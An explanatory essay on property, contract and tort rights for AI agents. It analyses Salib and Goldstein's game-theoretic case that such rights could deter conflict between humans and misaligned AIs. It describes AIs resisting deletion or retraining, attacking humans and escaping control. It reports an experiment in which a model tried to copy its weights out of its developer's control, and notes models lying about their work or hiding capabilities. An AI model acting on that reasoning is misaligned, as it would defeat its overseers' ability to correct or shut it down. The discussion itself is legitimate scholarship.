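# Property rights and economic autonomy for AI agents, including agent-run markets

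## What it means for an AI agent to own, trade and pay its own way

The debate over property rights for AI agents is about whether software that can earn and spend money should also be able to own it. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying or trading, over many steps. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman's example of telling an agent to take 100,000 dollars and make a million on a retail web platform within a few months. To do this, the agent would have to find suppliers, pay for advertising and collect money from customers.

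Agents already do simpler kinds of shopping. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes a checkout that OpenAI built into its chatbot, and an Amazon feature that buys goods for customers by sending their payment details to outside merchants. In these cases the agent spends the money of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The proposals in dispute would reduce or end the agent's dependence on a principal.

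### Property, title and keys

Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of powers to use a thing, exclude others from it, and transfer it. The owner of a van may drive it, keep other people from driving it, and sell it or give it away. A person can hold some of these powers without the rest, as when a tenant can use a flat and keep strangers out but cannot sell it. The law enforces all of these powers. If a neighbour drives off with the van, the owner can go to the police and to a court, where having the ignition key will not help the neighbour.

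Legal title is ownership that courts recognise and enforce. Whoever has title to money in a bank usually also has practical control of it, because the bank moves a deposit only on the account holder's instruction or under legal compulsion. But on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, anyone with an address's cryptographic key, in effect a long secret number, can sign a transfer, and the network processes it without checking who signed. This power to move the money is key control. A thief who copies the key gains key control but not title, and the victim's title may be worth little until someone finds the thief or freezes the tokens.

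An AI agent can have key control today because software can store a secret number and sign with it, but key control does not give the agent legal title.

### Persons, companies and private-law rights

Only a legal person can legally own property. *Should AI be given legal personality*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that includes owning property, making contracts, and suing or being sued in one's own name. Human beings have this status automatically, as natural persons. Corporations receive it by statute and are separate persons from the people who run them. Legislators and courts have also extended it to a river in New Zealand and to temples in India, so an entity doesn't have to be conscious to have it. Legal persons don't all have the same rights. A company, for example, can own a factory but cannot vote.

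Most proposals for AI concern a narrower set of rights, those of private law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists them as the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. Corporations already have all three. The rights depend on one another, because a party gains little from making contracts if it cannot own what it is paid, and little from owning property if it cannot sue when someone takes it.

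Corporations usually also have limited liability, which means creditors can reach the company's assets but not its owners'. Suppose a company holds 500 dollars and causes 20,000 dollars of damage. Its victims can collect 500 dollars from it, and they bear the other 19,500 unless the company was insured or somebody else is also at fault. The shareholders lose only what they invested. This rule encourages people to invest in ventures they don't manage, but it can leave strangers with some of the losses.

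Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), analyses AI personhood as a grant of this shield. He names three features that set AI entities apart from ordinary firms. One is that they cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread one risky activity over many entities with hardly any money in each. Another is that many would run on the same underlying model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

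### The default legal position

Today AI systems are the property of the companies that create them, as Salib and Goldstein put it, and have neither rights nor duties of their own. In English law, likewise, an AI system cannot be legally liable because it has no legal status, according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025). That article covers a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

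Because an AI agent cannot hold title to property, anything it earns belongs to a person or company. The firm that built the underlying model and the customer who puts the agent to work are usually different parties. Their contract normally determines who keeps the proceeds, and it is usually the customer.

Some American states deny AI legal personhood by statute. A Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, as well as for bodies of water and atmospheric gases (Utah Legislature, 2024). Idaho and North Dakota had passed comparable laws in 2022 and 2023. In June 2026, bills were pending in five more states, and Oklahoma's lower house had passed another by 94 votes to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). The more detailed Missouri Senate bill would bar AI from owning property and from serving as a company's manager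 or director, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

An agent can still make a deal that courts will enforce. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that long predates today's chatbots. It defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to cover any program that someone uses to act without human review. Under the Massachusetts General Court's enactment, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such programs can form a contract between the parties using them even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the resulting terms.

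The contract binds the people who use the programs. In the common law of agency, only a person can be an agent, so an "AI agent" is legally an instrument of whoever uses it. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that a shopping agent can probably bind its user, with one large exception: a user who had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error may be able to escape the transaction, even if the error was the user's own. Providers cannot remove that protection in their terms of service. Virginia has a separate act for dealings in computer information. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* allows a court to grant relief if fraud or an electronic mistake produced the apparent acceptance.

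The fullest recent treatment comes from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts template statutes on trade for countries to enact if they choose. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with the problem in stages:

- A contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it.
- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was, that procedure governs. Otherwise the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who stood to benefit.
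- Surprise alone does not undo the attribution. An optional article softens this. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If an agent offers $500 for a $5 cable, a seller who can see that something has gone wrong may not be able to hold the buyer to that price. The guide describes automated systems as tools without independent will or legal personality. It also separates attribution from liability. Deciding whose act it was is normally a first step, and other law then determines what that person owes.

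These rules may not work as cleanly as their wording suggests. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that most ordinary contract doctrine survives, but that the moment of agreement becomes hard to identify, because it could be the user's first instruction, a standing setting, the merchant's presentation of terms or the payment authorisation. Harm outside contracts raises separate difficulties. A bill that California's governor signed in October 2025 stops developers from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI acted autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). The Law Commission, quoted in Legal Cheek, worries about "liability gaps", cases in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system did.

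### One agent, 500 dollars, three degrees of autonomy

An agent can have a great deal of economic freedom while owning nothing. An agent might spend money under delegated authority, run a business for human owners, or hold assets for itself. Following the same money through each arrangement helps to distinguish them.

Suppose Ana, who has a small print shop, lets an agent spend up to 500 dollars on paper. This is delegated authority, which means permission to spend or trade a principal's money within set limits. The money is Ana's until the agent pays, and then she owns the paper. She can stop a payment by withdrawing her permission, and her card issuer can decline the payment. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that companies providing agents also build in confirmation prompts and caps on purchase size. If the agent orders the wrong paper, Ana owes the merchant unless the rule on correcting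 errors releases her from the purchase. She may have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on its terms.

Now suppose Ana forms a company, puts in the 500 dollars as its capital and lets the agent decide what to print, what to charge and whom to pay. This is an AI-run company, a legal entity in which an AI agent makes the decisions. The company owns the money, and Ana owns shares in the company. The agent owns neither, although it may decide where every dollar goes. The bank or a court can still stop a payment, and so can Ana if she has kept a director's powers. The company is liable for its debts and for any harm it causes, up to the value of its assets. Ana could lose her 500 dollars, or more if she was personally at fault. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware proposal that would build on this form by giving an agent its own legal entity within a supervised trial scheme.

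The last arrangement is meant to remove the human owner. Ana converts the 500 dollars into a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency, sends it to an address whose key only the agent holds, and tells the agent to keep whatever it earns. Under current law, the agent controls the key but has no legal title to the tokens. A court would look for a person who owns them and would probably decide that Ana does. She might reply that she gave the money away, but a gift needs a recipient capable of owning it. Even as the legal owner, Ana could not stop a payment, because she does not have the key. She could switch off the agent's computer, if it is hers, but then no one could move the money. The token's issuer may be able to freeze it.

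Liability is even less clear. The UNCITRAL approach points to the person who uses the system. That describes Ana on the first day, but much less so two years later if she has forgotten about the agent and it has been renting its own servers.

These answers would change if the law gave the agent private-law rights. The agent would own the 500 dollars and could sue a thief for them. Ana would have no special right to block a payment, although a court could still order a freeze. People the agent harmed would sue the agent and could collect only what it had. The Law Commission recognised this problem. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of its paper, an AI would need to hold funds and assets before anyone could meaningfully hold it to account, and arranging that is complex. An AI with legal status but no money could serve as a "liability shield" for its developer.

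### Income, and why prediction markets come up

A self-funding agent is one whose expected income covers its running costs without a human sponsor. If Ana's agent uses ten dollars of computing a day, 500 dollars will keep it running for fifty days, and to last longer it must earn an average of ten dollars a day. It doesn't need to own the money to do this, and owning a fortune wouldn't make it self-funding if it never earned anything. Human control is most affected when an agent both has the key to its money and earns enough to pay for its own computing, because it then no longer depends on Ana's willingness to fund it.

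Prediction markets are one proposed source of that income. They sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. A contract's resolution is the decision on whether the event happened, which determines who is paid. A price of 60 cents corresponds roughly to a 60 per cent chance. If the agent spends its 500 dollars at that price, it gets 833 contracts. If the true chance is 70 per cent, their expected payout is about 583 dollars, a gain of 83 dollars before fees, but the agent also has a 30 per cent chance of losing its whole stake.

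The attraction of prediction markets is that a winning contract pays the same to a professor, a hedge fund or a program, provided the market lets each of them trade. A freelance agent, by contrast, has to find a client who trusts it.

### The main positions

According to The Regulatory Review, state legislators who have voted against AI personhood want to keep companies from shifting liability onto their software. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that personhood would open the financial and political system to machines for which no human is answerable. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants his country to recognise companies that AI agents own and operate. In an exchange with Harari, he replies that legal status would make such entities easier to govern,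 because the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, set out grounds for rights that do not depend on consciousness, one of which is that rights could counter corporate power over AI. Salib and Goldstein want future human-level systems to have private-law rights to keep humans safe, reasoning that parties who can trade with each other have less reason to fight.

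## The argument that property and contract rights would keep the peace between humans and AIs

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, including systems that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their owners or users do not want. They expect many future systems to be misaligned, and they base their case for these private-law rights on that expectation. Most people who favour rights for AIs begin with the possibility that AIs could suffer. Salib and Goldstein consider that question too uncertain to build law on, so they reason only about how a system that pursues a goal would behave, whether or not it feels anything.

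The argument concerns AIs that don't exist yet. They could replace human labour across much of the economy and carry out long plans. They would also be moderately powerful, meaning they would have some chance of escaping human control but couldn't be sure of winning a fight. People can reliably switch off anything weaker, and the article classed the systems that existed when it was published in 2026 as weaker.

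### Why both sides attack

A company owns its AI, so it may delete or retrain the AI at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will want the replacement. But the AI can't achieve its goals after it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would take the company's side, so the AI also has a reason to act against many more people than the company's managers.

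Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by doing anything that would stop people from pursuing their own goals. Either side would want its attack to have permanent effects, since an opponent that survives can strike back. They call the game the "state of nature", after philosophers' term for life without law. In each cell of the table below, the AI's payoff comes first.

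| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own.

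The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order rests on four assumptions: that a winner can take the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that striking is better than waiting to be struck, and that two attacks destroy more than one attack does. Salib and Goldstein concede that other games might fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because scholars often use it to model conflict and because it is the hardest to escape.

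### Why punishment and a right to exist fall short

A law that forbids AIs to attack people and punishes those that do would not deter the AI in this game, because it already expects to be deleted. A fine or a prison sentence can't make its prospects any worse.

A gentler idea is to protect the AI's existence by law. Companies would need an AI's consent to delete it or rewrite its goals, but they could still make it work full-time for their own ends. Under such a law, the hostile option for humans is to exploit the AI, and the peaceful option for the AI is to obey.

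| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This produces a kind of peace, because an exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, while humans get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone. But humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI. If they stopped out of kindness, its best move would be to attack them, which would give it 5,000.

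The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, perhaps because wars are a little more destructive. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since 3,999 beats 3,000 and 1,000 beats nothing. Legal protection works by moving an amount *t* from humans to the AI when humans exploit and the AI obeys. The AI will obey only if *t* is more than 1,000. Humans keep 3,999 − *t*, and they get 3,000 from ignoring the AI, so they will prefer to exploit it only if *t* is less than 999. No number meets both conditions. In general, such a transfer can work only if a lone attacker would get more than 4,000.

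Even where a suitable transfer exists, the AI has reason to doubt that it will last. Humans give something up for all the protection they grant, so they are always tempted to withdraw it. The temptation grows if they expect AIs to become stronger, because a party that is ahead now and expects to fall behind does best to strike early. Salib and Goldstein cite the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as conflicts that may have started this way.

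### Breaking one large game into many small ones

Their alternative is to give each side something to gain from the other's survival. They begin with an ordinary sale, in which a buyer agrees to pay 3 for goods the buyer values at 6. If both keep their word, each ends up with 3. Without a court, though, each would do better to take what the other hands over and give nothing in return. Both can foresee this, so they don't trade, and each ends up with 1.

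| What happens | Payoffs without enforceable contracts | Payoffs with enforceable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side performs | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one side performs | 0 for the honest side, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Both sides perform | 3 each | 3 each |

An enforceable contract changes the middle row. The honest party sues, the court awards damages, and each side has 2 after legal costs. A party now gets 2 by cheating an honest partner and 3 by being honest, and it gains nothing by cheating a partner who also cheats, so both parties honor the contract.

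Salib and Goldstein argue that a contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would fail because nobody could enforce it. If the AI broke the agreement and won, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps no humans left to bring it. They rely instead on small bargains, which an ordinary court could enforce against either side. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own purposes.

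The other private-law rights protect these bargains. If an AI could not sue for harm, for example, its customers could use threats to extort its labour instead of paying for it. The article's historical parallel is the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could seize their assets. People who had lent money to an imprisoned merchant could not get it back, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal.

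The last step is to combine the two games. In every round, each side may attack, or it may trade and either keep or break its word. One honest trade pays 3, and a successful surprise attack pays 5,000, so attacking looks far better. But an attack ends the game, while trade can go on. After 1,667 honest rounds each side has earned 5,001. If trade lasts that long, the game reduces to this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
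|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer always the best choice, because trading is better when the other side trades. Together, the parties can end up with more than 10,000, compared with at most 6,000 in the state of nature. Exchange creates the difference, so humans who broke a promise of contract rights would give up their own future gains. Salib and Goldstein think this makes the promise easier to believe than a promise of protection.

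Proponents support the idea with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. Among studies of trade between nations, about twice as many link trade to peace as to conflict. These findings make it plausible that commerce gives people a reason to avoid fighting, but they are much weaker evidence about AIs that might eventually need no trade at all. Even among humans, heavy trade between the European powers did not prevent war in 1914.

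### How much trade would be enough

The figure of 1,667 rounds does not include discounting, the practice of valuing a later gain below the same gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the round before, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. Otherwise, no number of rounds is enough. With one trade a day, *d* = 0.9994 means that gains lose about 20 per cent of their value per year of waiting, which a trader might well accept. With one trade a year, the loss would have to be below 0.06 per cent a year, which would require almost perfect patience.

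This may understate the argument's strength, because the combined game leaves out the 3,000 that each side gets in the state of nature simply from being left alone. If that sum is added back, which the article does not do, peace is worth 3,000 plus the discounted value of all future trade. A surprise attack is worth 5,000, so peace is worth more if the discounted value of future trade is more than 2,000.

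Suppose trade brings each side 300 a year, starting now:

- If each year counts for 90 per cent of the year before, future trade is worth 300/0.1 = 3,000. Peace is worth 6,000, and neither side gains from a surprise attack.
- If each year counts for 80 per cent of the year before, future trade is worth 300/0.2 = 1,500. Peace is worth 4,500, and a surprise attack pays.
- The two are equal at 85 per cent.

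The discount can reflect the chance that trade will stop, as well as impatience. A perfectly patient AI that saw a 20 per cent chance each year of humans repealing its rights would be in the second case and would attack. Humans would also attack if they saw the same chance each year that the AI would stop needing them. The condition has to hold for each side separately, because one side's large gains don't restrain the other.

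The article's appendix gives a formal demonstration with only three rounds. A lone attacker gets 10, two attackers get 2 each, and each round of honest trade adds 4 for each side, so three honest rounds yield 12, more than the lone attacker's 10. The result depends on the odd assumption that an attacker's total is 10 no matter what it has already earned. An AI that attacked in the last round would therefore give up the 8 it had earned in the first two. If it could keep the 8, which seems more natural for goods it has already used, it would finish with 18 and would attack. Humans would expect this and attack earlier, the AI would foresee that too, and trade would never start. Elsewhere Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. That is a safer basis for their argument, which then depends on how long each side expects to remain useful to the other.

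### Mutual attack is still an equilibrium

Suppose future trade is worth a million to each side, but the AI is sure that humans are about to attack. It gets nothing if it trades and 1,000 if it attacks, so it attacks. Humans who are sure that the AI is about to attack reason the same way. Mutual attack is therefore still an equilibrium, no matter how much trade is worth.

Salib and Goldstein say this themselves. Their final game is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will go after the stag if he trusts the other to do so. This is better than a prisoner's dilemma, where trust would not help because each side gains by betraying a trusting partner. But rights only turn a conflict of interest into a coordination problem, which frightened parties can still fail to solve.

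They expect rational players to coordinate on trade because it is better for both sides and because it is "risk dominant", meaning roughly that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack. Their numbers don't quite support the second reason. Against such an opponent, attacking earns 3,000 on average, halfway between 5,000 and 1,000. Trading earns half the value of peaceful trade, so peaceful trade must be worth more than 6,000 to be risk dominant, but the table gives its value only as more than 5,000. In the appendix, the two choices tie at an average of 6 each.

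In the worked example, if future trade is worth 3,000, the AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If future trade is worth 11,000, a 10 per cent chance is enough. More valuable trade makes peace easier to reach, but some trust is always necessary.

Legal rights could help keep the peace even if they changed nobody's payoffs. An AI could take them as evidence that humans meant to trade, and years of honoured contracts would add to that evidence. Salib and Goldstein compare this to nuclear agreements, in which rivals build confidence by repeatedly exchanging and checking information. The hope is reasonable, but it assumes that each side can read the other's signals correctly.

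### What the model assumes

The model has only two players, although there are billions of people and may be many AIs. Salib and Goldstein reply that classic studies of war also treat whole nations as single players. They add that millions of copies of one AI would in effect be one actor if they had the same goal and could coordinate, and that the first such AI might discourage investment in rivals. That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own account of several companies racing one another. If AIs with different goals arrived together, one could attack while the others traded, and people might not know which was which.

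Treating humans as a single player is a bigger problem. The article notes that a company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefit, while everyone is exposed to the AI's retaliation. A single player would weigh that danger, but a company may not. The reply is that law exists to solve such problems. It sets expectations that millions of people follow, and it could stop a company from making that decision alone.

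The argument applies only to an AI of moderate power, which has something to lose from war. In one of the article's examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40 per cent from war, so both would do better to divide the whole peacefully. An AI that was certain to win without losses would have no such reason to bargain. Salib and Goldstein accept this and say that against such an AI people are "dead either way", with or without AI rights.

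The natural worry is that rights would help a moderate-power AI become that strong. It could earn money for years, buy chips and weapons, and then attack. They answer that without rights a moderate-power AI would attack anyway, so rights can't make war more likely. At worst they postpone it and make it harder for people to win. To prevent even that, they would attach duties to the rights:

- AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence.
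- They would have to report what they use their computing power for, and might have to give regulators copies of themselves.
- Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI towards uncontrollable power, even if it had harmed no one yet.

With property and contract rights, an AI would have wealth and future income to lose, so punishment could deter it. The proposal would also deny AIs any right to privacy, to reproduce or to improve themselves. For extra security, it includes an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt an AI far more than people.

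Much of this reply rests on the prisoner's dilemma. If war is nearly certain without rights, a delay does little harm and may bring peace. But if engineers could control a moderately capable AI by technical means, and it lacked only the money to break free, granting it property would make it dangerous when it had posed little danger before. Salib and Goldstein respond that an AI so close to being dangerous was never low-power, since it could also have gained resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. That may be right by definition, but it doesn't help a legislator who must decide beforehand which kind of AI she is dealing with.

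Salib and Goldstein point out that companies, judges and police officers live under national law and mostly follow it. This addresses the concern that people might respect AIs' rights only when it suits them, as some international relations scholars think states do with international law. A judge won't enforce an AI's contract against a clear statute just because she thinks it would help keep the peace, and a company won't open a bank account for its outdated model unless the law requires it. Salib and Goldstein also deny that custom could replace law, as it sometimes does among neighbours, because an economy of strangers is too large and complex.

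This shows that law can restrain individuals, but a legislature can still change it. The argument is that humans wouldn't repeal AI rights because they would lose valuable trade. If that trade became less valuable, the rights would become less secure just as the reason for peace weakened.

The rights must be in place by the time the first moderate-power AI appears, and nobody is likely to know exactly when that will be. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant them early, as soon as an AI can use them to its own benefit. They compare today's systems to children, who can legally cancel their contracts because they make foolish ones. Granting rights early would also be convincing evidence that people are sincere partners, because they would be giving up the option of forcing a weak AI to work and paying it instead.

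Rights granted early might be hard to undo. Proponents answer that if AIs tried and failed to seize power, people would quickly unite and override the rights. This answer weakens the rest of the argument, because rights reassure their holders less when people can easily take them back. An AI that expects to lose its rights after a scare has to allow for the chance that trade will end, and the scare might come from another AI that it can't control.

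### Whether people would have anything to sell

All of this depends on continued trade, which requires people to have something that AIs want. At first, people may be better at some jobs, such as delicate work with their hands. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to overtake people at every valuable task eventually, but they argue that trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage, which economists have long used to explain trade between rich and poor countries.

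Suppose there are two kinds of work, research and care:

| | Research per hour | Care per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 100 |
| **Human** | 1 | 10 |

The AI is a hundred times better at research and ten times better at care. But the AI gives up one unit of research for each unit of care it provides, while the human gives up only a tenth of a unit. Because the human gives up less, economists say the human has a comparative advantage in care.

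Suppose the AI trades half a unit of research for each unit of care. In an hour, the human provides 10 units of care and receives 5 units of research, compared with the 1 unit the human could have produced alone. The AI gives up 5 units of research for this care, instead of the 10 it would have given up to provide the care itself. The human and the AI both gain, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

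The article's example is an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI always has a better use for its computing power than steering a robot around its server room. It would pay people to maintain the servers, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein, who take this point from the economist Noah Smith, think such work might make people very rich. The peace argument requires only that the AI value this work enough to keep the peace.

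### Cheap copies and falling wages

An AI's time is expensive in these examples because it is scarce, but software can be copied. If care is in short supply, the owner of an AI can run another copy to provide it, with no loss of research. AI workers would then be more like factory goods, which firms produce until the price falls close to the cost of making one more.

The same table can be expressed in dollars. While AIs are scarce, renting one might cost $1,000 an hour. It provides 100 units of care in that hour, so care costs $10 a unit, and a human who provides 10 units an hour can charge up to $100. If firms can instead run as many copies as they like for $1 an hour each, the price of the chips and electricity, care falls to one cent a unit and the human can charge at most ten cents an hour.

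The human's comparative advantage in care hasn't changed, since the human still gives up a tenth of a unit of research to provide a unit of care, while the AI gives up a whole one. Both sides can therefore still gain from trade, but the theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the human's gain is enough to live on. If food, heating and housing come to two dollars for every hour worked, the human can't survive on a wage of ten cents an hour. Things that AIs produce would also become cheaper, which would help. But food and housing need land and energy, and if the copies and their data centres compete for these, the cost of living might not fall with the wage.

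Salib and Goldstein anticipate part of this. They agree that AIs won't be short of time, because they can copy themselves, but they think chips or energy will probably limit the number of copies. If chips are the limit, human labour stays useful because it doesn't use them. An AI could hire people, pay them in energy or medicine, and save its chips for more valuable work. If energy is the limit, the AI would do better to take the world's power supply for itself and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors, which would make chips the limit again.

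All human wages would then depend on a lasting shortage of chips. The shortage could last for some time because advanced chips are hard to make. But high computing prices reward anyone who builds more chip factories or gets more work out of each chip, and AIs that are better than people at engineering would be good at both. Chips also need electricity, so energy may well be the next limit as chips become plentiful. Salib and Goldstein claim only that human labour could stay valuable for longer than many people expect, and they say that private-law rights will do little good once comparative advantage runs out.

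The peace argument could fail well before that. In the worked example, future trade had to be worth more than 2,000 to each side, but comparative advantage shows only that it is worth more than nothing. If human labour were worth 50 to an AI over all future years, trade would benefit both sides, but the AI would still gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein argue that a more capable AI has more to gain from handing its lesser tasks to people, because its own time is worth more. The land and power stations that people occupy would also be worth more to it, and the model doesn't show whether their value would grow faster than the gains from trade.

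People who couldn't live on their wages might still live on what they own. An AI could buy or rent their land, and might prefer this to a war that would damage it. Salib and Goldstein count this as a reason for peace, but only until AIs have acquired the resources. People would then have only their labour to offer.

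## The arguments from prosperity, fairness and the stability of ownership

Even people with no labour to sell could gain if letting AIs own property made the whole economy richer. In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of an academic article, Salib and Goldstein argue that it would. The article compares the default arrangement, in which companies own their AIs and everything the AIs produce, with serfdom and slavery, which enriched the people who controlled the workers and made everyone else poorer.

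An AI that can't keep what it earns has little reason to work hard or to invent anything. It may also not end up where its work is worth most, because it has no wages to compare and its owner may restrict where it works. OpenAI, for instance, might not let its best models do research for its competitor Anthropic. The law can't hold the AI to a promise or make it pay for harm, so it influences the AI only indirectly, through a person or company.

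Private-law rights are supposed to fix these problems. Property rights would let an AI keep part of the wealth it creates and start a firm when it saw an opportunity that people had missed. Contract rights and the right to sue would serve the same purposes as in the peace argument. Companies would still have a reason to build such systems, because the law could give them a share of the systems' earnings.

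The evidence comes from human labour. The article cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that abolishing Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39 to 86 per cent and GDP by nearly 18 per cent. After the Soviet Union collectivised its farms, about 3 per cent of sown land stayed private and produced roughly half of the country's food. Energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. The serfdom study is the most useful because the other two comparisons also reflect central planning, which distorted prices and investment as well as work.

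### Whether a trained system needs wages

A serf wanted food, rest and a better life for his children regardless of his lord's orders, whereas an AI gets its goals from training, along with its skills. If a developer managed to train a system that cared only about doing its task well, the system would work at full effort without being rewarded. The incentive argument therefore holds only if training at least partly fails to produce such a system. Salib and Goldstein expect it to fail, and they point out that current models sometimes lie about what they have done or hide what they can do.

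Some experimental evidence supports this. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, describes work by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, when the model learned that its developer was training it towards a new objective, it tried to copy its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, out of the developer's control in 35 to 80 per cent of cases. Without the information about training, it tried in 0.5 per cent. This suggests that a trained model can act to protect goals that its developer is trying to change, but not that it would write better code if it were paid. Researchers could test that by offering models resources for their own use and seeing whether their work improved, but the Windfall Trust article cites no such experiment.

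An AI can shirk only where nobody notices. A developer can grade short tasks and keep training the system until it does them well, but can't easily grade a year of research when nobody knows what the system could have discovered. Wages might help most with work that is hard to grade, but they would also give a misaligned system more money to spend on its goals.

A simpler remedy for misallocation is for owners to rent their AI systems to the highest bidder. An owner learns from the bids where the work is most valuable, and earns more by using the system there. Some work would still go undone, because the owner might refuse to serve a rival or might not believe the AI when it spotted an opportunity. Competition law could address refusals to serve rivals without giving the AI any property.

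Even if rights raised output, people would have to share it with the AIs. In the article's example, AIs consume half of all resources, and people come out ahead once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without rights. The article doesn't estimate how long this would take, but if rights raised annual growth from 2 to 4 per cent, it would take about 36 years. If they raised it only to 3 per cent, it would take about 71 years, and most adults alive at the start would not live to see the gain. These figures hold only if the AIs' share stays at half. If the human share kept shrinking by 2 per cent a year, one extra point of growth would never make up for it. The proposed answer is to tax large fortunes and redistribute them, whether people or AIs hold them.

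### Freedom as a bargain and freedom as a right

Some advocates of freedom for AIs make both a practical claim and a moral claim, which depend on different assumptions about what an AI is.

Advocates argue on practical grounds that an AI with unwelcome goals will hide them as long as honesty leads to retraining or deletion. If it could own property, they say, it could pursue those goals openly and negotiate over them. The usual example is a system that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. It could take a job and buy them if it had a bank account, whereas without rights it would have to deceive people or escape to get them. Like the peace argument, this one assumes only that the AI has goals and can plan. Advocates add that people would lose little by granting property rights if alignment turned out to be easy, since an AI that shared their aims could give them its income.

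But an AI that collects paperclips and earns a salary still wants more paperclips than its salary will buy. Suppose it owns a million dollars and could gain another million by fraud, with a 40 per cent chance that the authorities will catch it and take everything. Fraud leaves it with 1.2 million on average, so it commits the fraud. The chance of being caught would have to be above 50 per cent to deter it. Property gives the AI something to lose, but people would still have to watch it closely, and the policy was supposed to reduce that need.

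Advocates reply that people with very different aims mostly live in peace because crime seldom benefits the criminal, and that companies and states respond to incentives too. But most people don't work out the odds before deciding not to steal. They want the respect of others, and they help to punish the few who don't. Courts work partly because most judges would refuse a bribe even if nobody would find out. A legal system whose judges, police and citizens all took whatever they could get away with would need far stronger safeguards, and human history doesn't show that any would be enough.

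Advocates argue that it is morally wrong to deny a mind its freedom just because it runs on chips. Parents let their children grow up, acquire property and perhaps become powerful, without controlling what they will want. Advocates also ask us to imagine people genetically engineered to be servants, with any wishes of their own erased. Most of us would be horrified, and advocates see no relevant difference between these people and an AI with an equally sophisticated mind.

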